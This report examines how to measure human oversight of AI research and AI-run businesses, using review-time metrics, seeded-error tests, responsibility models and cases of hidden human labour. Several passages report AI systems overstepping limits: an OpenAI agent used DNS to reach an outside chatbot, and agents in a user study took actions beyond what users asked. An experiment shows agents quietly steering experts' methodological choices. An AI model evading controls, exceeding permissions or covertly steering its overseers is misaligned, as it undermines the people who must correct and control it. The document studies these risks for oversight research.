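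People still slow the agents down considerably. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of the time idle, waiting for a person. An agent that waits four minutes for every minute it works could do five times as much if it never had to wait. Pistillo and colleagues connect this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how fast the whole can go. The more of the work AI does, the more a company gains by removing the remaining human steps. The idle time is therefore evidence that people are still involved, but also a reason to expect them to be less involved later.

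### Measures that would show more

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for the effects of automation as well as its extent. Its central idea is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The paper defines oversight as both understanding the research and using that understanding to control it.

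Automation can change both how much oversight a company needs and how much it has. Oversight may become easier because agents keep extensive logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable for human staff. It may also become harder, because people who no longer do the work themselves can lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Faster progress can also make each decision more consequential and so increase the need for oversight. A count of AI-written code doesn't show whether the gap between needed and actual oversight is growing or shrinking.

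Pistillo and colleagues propose a set of measures for governments to require, more narrowly focused on review and decision-making. The two proposals overlap:

| What to find out | Chan and colleagues | Pistillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI decides | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Automation level of each kind of task; a list of decisions reserved for people |
| What agents may do alone | Lists of AI permissions | Computing power, training runs and tests that agents can use without approval |
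| How people spend their time | Researchers' time allocation | Not included |
| Whether oversight catches mistakes | Retrospective studies of how effective oversight was | Share of seeded errors that get past both monitors and people |
| How quickly people respond | Not a separate metric in the main recommendations | Time from action to flag, review and mitigation |
| Where control fails | Incidents in which AI subverts controls | Cases in which an agent made a reserved decision |

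Chan and colleagues also suggest less direct signs of automation, including the number of researchers, the distribution of computing power and the share of research spending that goes on capital. They think companies could most easily start by tracking researchers' time, permission lists and AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Retrospective studies of oversight would take the most effort, but they are the most likely to show whether the oversight worked. A company that starts with the easier metrics could therefore go a long time without knowing whether its oversight works.

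They don't expect any one metric to be enough. If AI's role in high-stakes decisions grew while people found more defects in its work, the combination would be more worrying than either trend alone. They recommend reporting sensitive information confidentially to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. This would protect commercial secrets, but an industry total could not show that one company had stopped reviewing its agents' work.

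### Time to flag, review and mitigate

The time people take to deal with a problem is among the easiest measures to define in Pistillo and colleagues' proposal. It is the sum of three delays: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to effective mitigation, such as shutting the agent down. The agent may be able to continue until the mitigation takes effect.

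An incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 shows why all three matter. One of its agents used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach a chatbot outside the company. The monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. If OpenAI had reported only the time to review, the figure would have been at most 18 minutes. The time to mitigation was about two hours and 48 minutes, nearly 90% of it after the review began.

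The long final delay could have had a good reason, since a reviewer needs time to understand what an agent is doing, and killing a harmless run can waste expensive work. A company could reduce this waste by pausing a suspicious run before investigating it. Reporting the time to the pause separately from the time to a full repair would then be useful.

Anthropic's human reviews are much slower. They almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. That is fast enough to find and correct a pattern of bad behaviour, but too slow to interrupt an agent that finishes its work in an hour. To interrupt one, Anthropic has to rely on the automated system that blocks actions and on whoever is running the agent.

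Pistillo and colleagues would also use this measure to alert governments. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could process only 50 a week, clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks. They concede that reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency.

Another difficulty with the example is that Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags a week, and people never read most of them. An extra 5,000 flags would create a backlog only if people had to read them all, and the filters might discard more instead. The average time to review would then stay the same during the kind of surge it was supposed to detect, because it includes only flags that someone reviewed. A company should therefore publish how many flags it closed without human review, as well as the delay for the rest. Similarly, Pistillo and colleagues ask for AI-resolved flags to be reported separately, with their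 own time to mitigation.

### How an average can hide AI-led research

A single percentage for a whole company can hide where AI leads. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten equally weighted tasks in each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. The index would be 26% whether AI led two or three tasks in every line, or all ten tasks in two lines and six elsewhere. In the first case, people would be closely involved in every line. In the second, agents in two lines could propose an idea, test it, interpret the result and choose the next idea, while people only approved the outputs.

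Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to publish automation levels for each category of task and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task. They call such a line a closed loop and warn that it could improve AI systems more or less automatically while the company-wide average stayed low. Anthropic's published results are totals, so they can't rule out a closed loop.

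Calling the loop "closed" may be too strong, since people still supervise the tasks that AI leads. The loop is closed in practice only if that supervision has become nominal, and to show this a company would also have to publish evidence about the approvals.

A company could also easily avoid the warning by keeping one minor task in each line for a person, such as writing the final summary, so that no line would ever be fully AI-led. Requiring companies to say which tasks people kept would help, because choosing the next experiment matters much more than writing up results.

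### Who sets the direction

Wheatley describes the risk of moving from "collaborates" to "leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. AI can also lead tasks that involve no such decisions, such as repairing a broken data pipeline from start to finish. Anthropic suggests that setting direction may be only a single-digit percentage of the work. If so, AI could lead more than 90% of a company's tasks while people still made every decision about what to study.

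In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured success as the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

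The unreviewed share of that project could have been close to 100% if measured by experiments, but it was zero if measured by decisions about what problem to solve and what would count as success.

An outside assessment by METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026, supports the view that people are still central. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for around 80% of the speedup. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

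The public can't check much of the reasoning behind this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but it warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

AI's judgment about what to do next is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 in which a researcher working with Claude had taken the session in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model from November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best from April 2026 won 64%. This suggests that newer models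 would need less correction if people let them choose the next step. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human could have done better.

Authorisation is a separate matter, because a company can reserve it for humans however good its models become. According to public documents that Pistillo and colleagues cite, senior people such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees currently make the consequential decisions, including whether to release a model. The evidence is mostly the companies' own descriptions of their procedures, which show who has the authority to decide but not how closely those people examine what agents submit to them.

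It is also unclear which decisions will remain reserved for humans. Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of "certain decisions" as AI takes on more of its research, but hasn't said which. Epoch AI's task list includes choosing the next experiment, committing large amounts of computing power and deciding what goes into the main model, but not safety decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents. A company could therefore let its agents make that decision without changing any rating on the list.

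## Testing whether human review changes anything

A company can reserve every important decision for people and still leave the outcome to its AI, if those people approve whatever the AI proposes. Review coverage, the fraction of decisions that reach a human reviewer, would be 100% at such a company, the same as at one where reviewers read every file and rejected half the proposals. Coverage is therefore only an upper limit on how much people examined. Finding out how much they did examine requires measuring what reviewers do with the cases they get or, better, testing the reviewers.

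### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known example is PXDX, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that didn't involve an AI agent. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, the investigative newsroom ProPublica (2023) reported that software checked whether the test or treatment on a claim matched the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If it didn't, the claim went to one of the company's doctors, who signed the denial. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing off 50 denials took about ten seconds.

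Doctors nominally reviewed all 300,000 of these claims, but each review was a click that took an average of 1.2 seconds, for a total of 100 hours. If a proper review takes five minutes, that was enough time to review only 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was simple code-matching and not AI, that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. The point about code-matching has some merit, because if a fixed rule settles the claim, a doctor who looked for longer would usually reach the same answer. But in that case the doctor contributes only a signature, and a patient whose claim is denied after treatment still gets the bill.

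Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that their plans promised a decision by a medical director. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others go ahead. The judge was ruling on whether the complaint was legally adequate and did not decide whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

### What a reviewer's records can show

Time per case is most informative when it is very short. A three-second approval isn't substantive review, even if the decision was right. A long time is harder to interpret, because the reviewer may have been reading closely, waiting for a slow screen or taking a break.

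Averages can also mislead. Each month, the manager of the AI-run shop makes 900 decisions with a three-second click and 100 after a six-minute review. The average is 39 seconds per decision, but none of the 1,000 decisions took close to that long, and the median is three seconds. A company that publishes review times should publish the whole distribution.

When measuring a reviewer's attention, activity is a poor substitute for time spent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes delivered code with a hidden defect. The programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also went without typing for 62% of the time when they dealt with the defect, against 43% when they missed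 it. Software that treats keystrokes as a sign of attention could therefore rank reviewers in the wrong order.

The override rate is the fraction of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes or rejects. A low rate fits both an accurate system and an absent reviewer, just as the high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts did. A high rate is ambiguous too. Let *p* again be the fraction of proposals that are faulty and *d* the detection rate, the fraction of those that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer also rejects a fraction *f* of the sound proposals by mistake, then:

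override rate = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*

When faults are rare, most overrides can easily be mistaken. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people who saw an ordinary approval prompt rejected 45% of an agent's unsafe proposals and 8.3% of its harmless ones. If reviewers who rejected proposals at the same rates received 1,000 proposals, 20 of them unsafe, they would reject nine of the unsafe proposals and about 80 of the harmless ones. About nine in ten of their overrides would be mistakes, even though the overall override rate of about 9% could look like evidence of active review. A company that cites its override rate should also say how many of the overrides were correct.

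If the reviewer sees the system's answer first, the agreement rate is simply 100% minus the override rate. It becomes a separate measure when the reviewer decides without seeing that answer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, which finds that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Suppose the manager agrees with the shop's agents in 97% of cases when their proposals are visible, but in only 80% of similar cases when the proposals are hidden. The 17-point difference is an estimate of how often the manager goes along with a proposal they wouldn't have reached alone.

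High agreement can mean little even when the reviewer can't see the system's answer. If the agents approve 95% of claims and a clerk approves 95% at random, they will agree on about 90% of the claims. Low agreement may mean that the agents judge poorly, that the clerk does, or that the cases have no clear answer.

The detection rate is the measure closest to what most people want from review. But a high rate could mean that the faults were obvious or that the reviewer rejects nearly everything, so it should be reported with the rate of mistaken rejections. A low rate may mean that the reviewer was careless or that the screen didn't show the evidence. The detection rate is also the hardest of these measures to obtain, because ordinary records don't identify the faulty decisions that the reviewer approved. An auditor can find some of them by re-examining a random sample of approvals. If faults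 are rare, the auditor may have to check thousands of approvals to find enough, so it is quicker to plant known faults among the decisions sent for review.

### Planting errors among real cases

A seeded error is a known fault that a tester deliberately places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. An auditor could run such a test at the shop as follows:

1. Collect mistakes that the agents have really made, or close copies. Someone outside the review team confirms that each one is wrong and that the reviewer's screen shows enough to tell.
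2. Decide in advance how many errors to plant and what will count as a catch.
3. Insert the errors at random times among the real cases, in the same format, and keep them rare.
4. Block the planted decisions further down the line, so that a missed one doesn't pay out any money.
5. Record each response and the reviewer's reason. If the fault is in the photograph and the reviewer rejects the refund because the customer's name looks odd, that isn't a catch.
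6. Divide the number of catches by the number of errors planted, and work out the margin of error. Do the same with a set of sound cases to find out how often the reviewer rejects those.

Pistillo and colleagues point to two precedents in the United States. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must test samples whose correct results they don't know alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. Screeners don't know which bags are tests, while laboratories generally know which samples are. US rules therefore require laboratories to handle test samples the same way as patients' samples, but a laboratory that takes extra care with them would be hard to catch.

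AI companies have used such tests on their automated monitors. Apollo Research planted failures of varying severity in real agents' records to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors would miss. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic says it hasn't run extensive evaluations of its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to ask what share of planted flaws get past both monitors and people, and what share of planted bad proposals people reject when an agent asks them to authorise a major decision.

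The result depends heavily on the choice of errors. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, the share of programmers who dealt with the hidden defect ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. A company could raise its score by planting only easy errors, so an outsider should choose the errors, or at least see the list.

### From a detection rate to the whole operation

Suppose the auditor plants 40 errors among the 1,000 decisions that reach the shop's manager in a month, and the manager catches 10. The detection rate is 25%, but with so few planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%. Narrowing it to plus or minus five percentage points would take nearly 300 planted errors, which would make more than a fifth of the cases in the manager's queue fake.

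The manager sees only 10% of the shop's 10,000 decisions. The chance that someone catches an error in a randomly chosen decision is therefore:

coverage × detection rate = 10% × 25% = 2.5%

Of every 100 errors the agents make, about ten reach the manager, who catches two or three.

This calculation assumes that errors are as common among the decisions the manager sees as among the rest. A good approval rule would make that false by sending the manager a larger share of the errors. Chatrath and colleagues, for example, send people the cases in which an agent reports low confidence. If half of the shop's errors were in the 10% of decisions that the manager sees, the manager would catch 12.5% of all errors. A poor rule could have the opposite effect. If the software selects decisions by price and most errors are in small refunds, the manager might see only 2% of the errors and catch 0.5% of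 all errors.

The 25% is also doubtful, because the manager normally examines only 100 of the 1,000 decisions. If the auditor scattered the 40 errors at random, about four would be among those 100, and a manager who never reads the rest should catch no more than that. Such a manager would catch ten by luck in fewer than one test in a hundred. Some of the errors may have been glaring enough to notice in three seconds, but it is at least as likely that the manager spotted something odd and began reading more closely. If the manager's ordinary detection rate is no more than 10%, people catch at most 1% of the shop's errors.

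Reviewers who suspect a test are more alert, so Pistillo and colleagues think these tests plausibly overstate how much people catch in ordinary work. The auditor can check this by comparing review times during the test with review times in earlier months. Planting a few errors every month would also help, because reviewers can't stay unusually alert indefinitely.

Permanent testing might improve the review, since it gives people a reason to keep looking. But the study by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that any such effect fades quickly. Participants dealt with a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

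### How much of the outcome is due to the human

The measures so far concern cases and mistakes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, wanted a single number for how much of what a system does is due to the person in it. They distinguish a person's assigned duties from that person's actual effect on outcomes, and they measure the effect using entropy, which is a measure of uncertainty. If an outcome *x* has probability *p*(*x*), the entropy in bits is:

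H = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero, and the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Let Z be the action that the system finally takes, and let Y stand for everything the automated part observed, concluded and recommended. The human's share of responsibility is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once everything on the machine's side is known. Douer and Meyer attribute all of this uncertainty to the human because their model has no other source of variation. The share is 0 if the machine's side fully determines the outcome and 1 if the two are independent.

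Suppose a refund agent recommends paying half of all claims and refusing the other half, and a clerk reverses 10% of each kind. Half of the claims still end in payment, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Suppose also that nothing else in the agent's data helps to predict which claims the clerk will reverse. Someone who knows the agent's recommendation then knows the outcome with 90% probability, and the remaining uncertainty is:

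H(Z | Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The clerk's responsibility is 0.47 ÷ 1, or 47%. It would be 8% if the clerk reversed only 1% of the recommendations, and zero if the clerk never reversed any. This percentage is different from the share of decisions the clerk changes, since a clerk who changes one decision in ten gets credit for nearly half of the outcome.

Under this measure, a clerk who sees only the agent's summary and applies a fixed rule to it has zero responsibility, however long the clerk spends on each case, because the summary determines the result. Douer and Meyer apply the model to weapons that select targets and need a person's involvement to fire. They conclude that the person's share of responsibility is often low even when the person has a major role, and that policies of keeping humans in the loop are therefore misleading.

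The measure is a flawed test of review because it doesn't account for whether the overrides were right. A clerk who reversed 10% of recommendations at random would also score 47%, and one who decided every claim by coin toss would score 100%. A clerk who reversed every recommendation would score zero, because the agent's answer would still predict the outcome perfectly. A clerk who carefully examined every claim and found that the agent was always right would also score zero.

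Douer and Meyer could reply that their model excludes a reviewer who rolls dice, because it assumes a rational person who knows how reliable the machine is and has some information of their own. It also assumes that the person and the machine both behave consistently over time, so a new AI model or refund policy would require new data. These assumptions are reasonable when engineers compare designs before building one, but much less safe when a company reports on its own staff, because it could raise its score by telling them to reverse a few decisions at random. The score would mean little unless it was reported with a detection rate.

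### When the agent's preference is set by a coin toss

According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that people who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, describes the task. Each participant worked with Claude Code for about an hour to estimate how much an advice programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, and then recommended expanding the programme or ending it. They had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent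 had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to give way if the data clearly supported the other.

Participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. The agent's preference was random, so the figure would have been 50% if the agent had no influence. This means the agent's support made people 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option. It also made them 53 points more likely to switch from a side they had already taken.

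The agent's direct push on the final recommendation had a weaker effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence. If the finding is correct, a company that reserves only the final decision for a person could leave much of the outcome to its agent, because the agent will have influenced the analysis behind that decision.

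The participants' own accounts were little help in detecting this. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with 233 people, in which neutral and covertly manipulative advisers received similar ratings. Asking reviewers whether they exercise their own judgment is therefore a poor way to find out.

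Both options were defensible, so the 86% is not an error rate. A busy expert can reasonably accept a good argument on a question that could go either way, and the trial doesn't show that the same people would have accepted a bad method. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This is a small procedural weakness, but it is unlikely to explain such a large main effect.

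### Approving what the agent should not do

In other experiments, the agent's proposals were plainly wrong. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second left the review to a model. A third set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

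The rules gave the least protection, blocking 20 percentage points less of the overreach than case-by-case approval did and 14.5 points less than the model did. This was mostly because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and usually said yes when the agent asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, so about 90% of these failures would appear in an approval log as human decisions.

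In Yan's study, people in the group with rules saw about 11 prompts each and blocked less than people who saw all 18, which complicates the idea that fewer prompts lead to closer attention. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. In Anthropic's much longer test with planted dangerous commands, refusals became much rarer as the number of prompts grew. The groups in Yan's study also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of prompts.

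Expertise and confidence don't guarantee detection either. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, yet they dealt with just 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat better evidence, averaging 4.1 when they succeeded and 3.5 when they didn't. They dealt with 51% of the defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. By then they had seen how their earlier solutions performed, although practice may also have helped.

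### Workload and better review screens

Reviewers can't catch problems that their screen doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the software to approve everything. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run.

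Hossain and colleagues tested how much a better screen helps. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the request itself reveals the problem. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposals, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens:

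| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

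Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary, which in the invoice example would say that the file was built from the full invoice rows, may have helped further. But the 95% interval for its adjusted 7.9-point advantage over the log ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Reviewers still missed some violations that depended on a chain of several steps, approving 7 of 30 such proposals with each screen. People may also be less suspicious in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of the proposals are unsafe.

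Review was better with the summary but took more effort. The median decision took twice as long as with the short description, and reviewers reported a much heavier workload. At those speeds, the shop's manager would need about nine hours a month to review 1,000 decisions, instead of four and a half. If a company improves its screens without giving reviewers more time, they may just click through decisions faster. The summary also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, that software detected 89% of violations, and a reviewer who relied on the summaries would probably miss the rest.

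Supervising an agent can also narrow what people notice. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who watched an agent use websites were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often avoided the designs by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, without identifying the trick. But they concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Stopping at any surprise is sensible when a stop does little harm, but in a refund department it would mean refusing many honest customers.

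Companies can also save reviewers' effort by asking them about only part of a case. Tan and colleagues tested this idea on peer reviews and derived a rule for choosing which human judgments to ask for. A human judgment is most useful when it varies in ways that the AI's assessment doesn't track and that variation affects the final result. Its usefulness doesn't depend on the size of the gap between human and AI scores. For example, if the shop's agent overrates the damage in every photograph by the same amount, software can correct for it. The shop should ask a clerk if the agent gives nearly every photograph the same score.

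Reviewers still need to know the work, whichever of these designs is used. The seven programmers who rated themselves advanced dealt with 57% of the hidden defects, and the six beginners dealt with 17%. Experience of using AI agents made no measurable difference. Mitchell and colleagues warn that knowledge of the work fades when people stop doing it themselves, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. They recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and helping them keep up their skills. At the shop, the clerks could settle some claims from scratch each week, without seeing the agent's answers. Comparing the two sets of answers would also show how often the clerks and the agent agree when neither has influenced the other.

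## Hidden human labour behind services sold as automated

Unlike unread approvals, hidden labour makes an operation look more automated than it is, because the company credits people's work to software.

People can be involved in a supposedly automated service in four ways. They can do the task themselves, as when a contractor reads a complaint about a cracked kettle and pays the refund in the AI agent's name. They can take over only when the agent gets stuck, as remote assistants do for driverless cars. They can check the agent's answer before the customer receives it. Or they can label cases afterwards, for example by recording what a photograph really showed, so that engineers can improve the agent.

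When workers only label decisions afterwards, the machine still makes the live decision. A company could employ 500 labellers and have an unreviewed share of 100%, while a company whose 20 contractors settle every claim has an unreviewed share of zero. The number of workers is therefore of little use without knowing when they act. This difference in timing also gives a company facing awkward questions a reason to describe its workers as labellers or as handlers of rare failures.

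### Nate

Nate marketed an app that would complete a purchase on any shopping website with one tap. When a customer clicked "buy" on a pair of sneakers, for example, AI would supposedly choose the size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the order. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2025), alleges in a civil complaint that the founder, Albert Saniger, used this claim to raise over $42 million between 2019 and 2022. Investors received a pitch document describing an assistant "able to transact online without human intervention", and Saniger told one investor that the average order took ten seconds.

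In February 2020 an investor asked Saniger about the failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved", which was close to asking what share of orders was completed without people. Saniger replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the websites that Nate's target customers used most. His figures covered "the automation piece only" and assumed a user base that represented the entire world, so even at face value they didn't quite answer the question. According to the SEC, people were completing virtually every order by hand at the time.

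The same investor had already tried the app and the purchase had gone through, but that couldn't show whether software or a person had placed the order. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could quickly complete those investors' later orders.

In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee told Saniger in a message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York puts it at "effectively zero percent" in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* and alleges that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases. Nate tracked the rate on an internal dashboard, but Saniger allegedly restricted access to it, told employees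 to keep the rate secret and justified this by calling the data a trade secret. If so, the company had the figure the investor had asked for.

The zero applies to only part of the app's history. From the autumn of 2021, Nate used bots to complete a significant portion of orders without manual work. These simple programs could buy only from websites they had been trained on, and Saniger had told investors that such bots crashed whenever a shop added a product. Orders completed by bots involved no hidden workers, but they didn't use the promised AI either, so claims of automation and claims of AI need to be checked separately.

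The news site The Information questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), Saniger allegedly maintained afterwards that people dealt only with payment risk, data labelling, training and purchases in certain "edge cases". In the terms used above, the government alleges that Saniger falsely described people who were doing the task as people who labelled data and handled failures.

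No court has ruled on the allegations. Saniger pleaded not guilty to one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud in December 2025, and the court granted a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain, as MLex reported. In June 2026, Quinn Emanuel described both cases as in their early stages. In the criminal case, pretrial motions were due in September and the court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026. The SEC's case was slower because the agency had to serve Saniger in Spain, and the first conference was due on 26 June. The SEC wants the money returned with interest, a civil penalty and a ban on Saniger running a public company. Earlier cases over false AI claims mostly ended in settlements, so the SEC's case could be the first to test its theory at trial.

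### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. Its case is better established than Nate's because the SEC made formal findings, though Presto settled without admitting or denying them. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), also specifies the role people played in the system.

In the version that Presto built itself and deployed from September 2022, speech recognition turned the customer's words into text. An off-site worker, often in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order. The system then converted a confirmation into speech for the customer. People entered 100% of orders, and the software couldn't process one without them. In a more advanced version, which Presto piloted from June 2023, people still entered about 70% of orders.

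Meanwhile, Presto claimed in five registration statements that the product eliminated human order taking. It also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, which counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. If a worker in Manila entered an order and the cashier in the restaurant did nothing, the order counted as non-intervention. The rate may have helped restaurant owners see how often their staff would have to step in, but investors took it to mean that no human was involved. In January 2023, one executive warned colleagues that Presto was advertising its accuracy "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

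In November 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation, Presto corrected its earlier claims and disclosed that over 70% of orders needed a human agent. A month later it corrected that disclosure too, explaining that the figure came from the few restaurants testing the advanced version and that at most locations 100% of orders needed one. It also reported that its non-intervention rate averaged 85% and reached 95% or more at only certain restaurants.

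The units at Presto's largest customer ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto's executives knew that people supported that system to some extent, but the SEC found that they did not know in detail how much. A buyer of AI services can therefore pass on a false claim about human involvement without employing hidden workers itself.

The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating securities law. The settlement required no payment, and the SEC took the company's poor finances into account (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*).

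### Two disputed cases

Amazon's Just Walk Out technology uses cameras and shelf sensors to charge shoppers for what they take, so they can leave without stopping at a till. In 2024, The Information reported that about 700 of every 1,000 Just Walk Out sales in 2022 needed human review. Amazon disputed this, saying that its workers mainly annotated video to improve the system and validated only a small minority of purchases, when the technology couldn't determine what a shopper had taken. It also denied that people watched shoppers live to produce their receipts.

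These accounts differ over timing as much as over numbers. If people checked 700 of 1,000 sales before Amazon charged the shopper, 30% of sales were charged without prior review. If they checked 50 before the charge and annotated another 650 afterwards, the share was 95%. The figure of 700 is consistent with both cases, and Amazon's reply doesn't resolve the question, since a small minority could be 1% of sales or 20%.

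Builder.ai, a London company that sold custom-made apps, employed hundreds of developers to write them as ordinary outsourced programming. When the company became insolvent in May 2025, a false claim spread online that its AI assistant, Natasha, was really 700 engineers in India. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, spoke to former engineers and found that the company had built real AI tools on top of commercial language models. Using hundreds of people to impersonate a code generator would make little sense, since customers would notice that the code took days to arrive.

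Two less colourful claims are better supported. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated how much its AI did and relied mostly on human engineers. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the company's 2024 sales were about $55 million, a quarter of the $220 million it had previously given. Coverage of the collapse often mentioned both claims together, but the sales figures are not evidence of how much work was automated.

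### The shop that Claude ran

Some businesses are billed as run by AI and disclose what people do. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The experiment, Project Vend, gave the model control over what to stock, what to charge and how to answer customers. People did the following:

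- They set up the shop, provided the starting money and wrote the agent's instructions.
- Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and inspected the shop when the agent asked.
- Andon Labs also played the part of the wholesalers, which the agent didn't know.
- Customers took their own goods and paid at a tablet.

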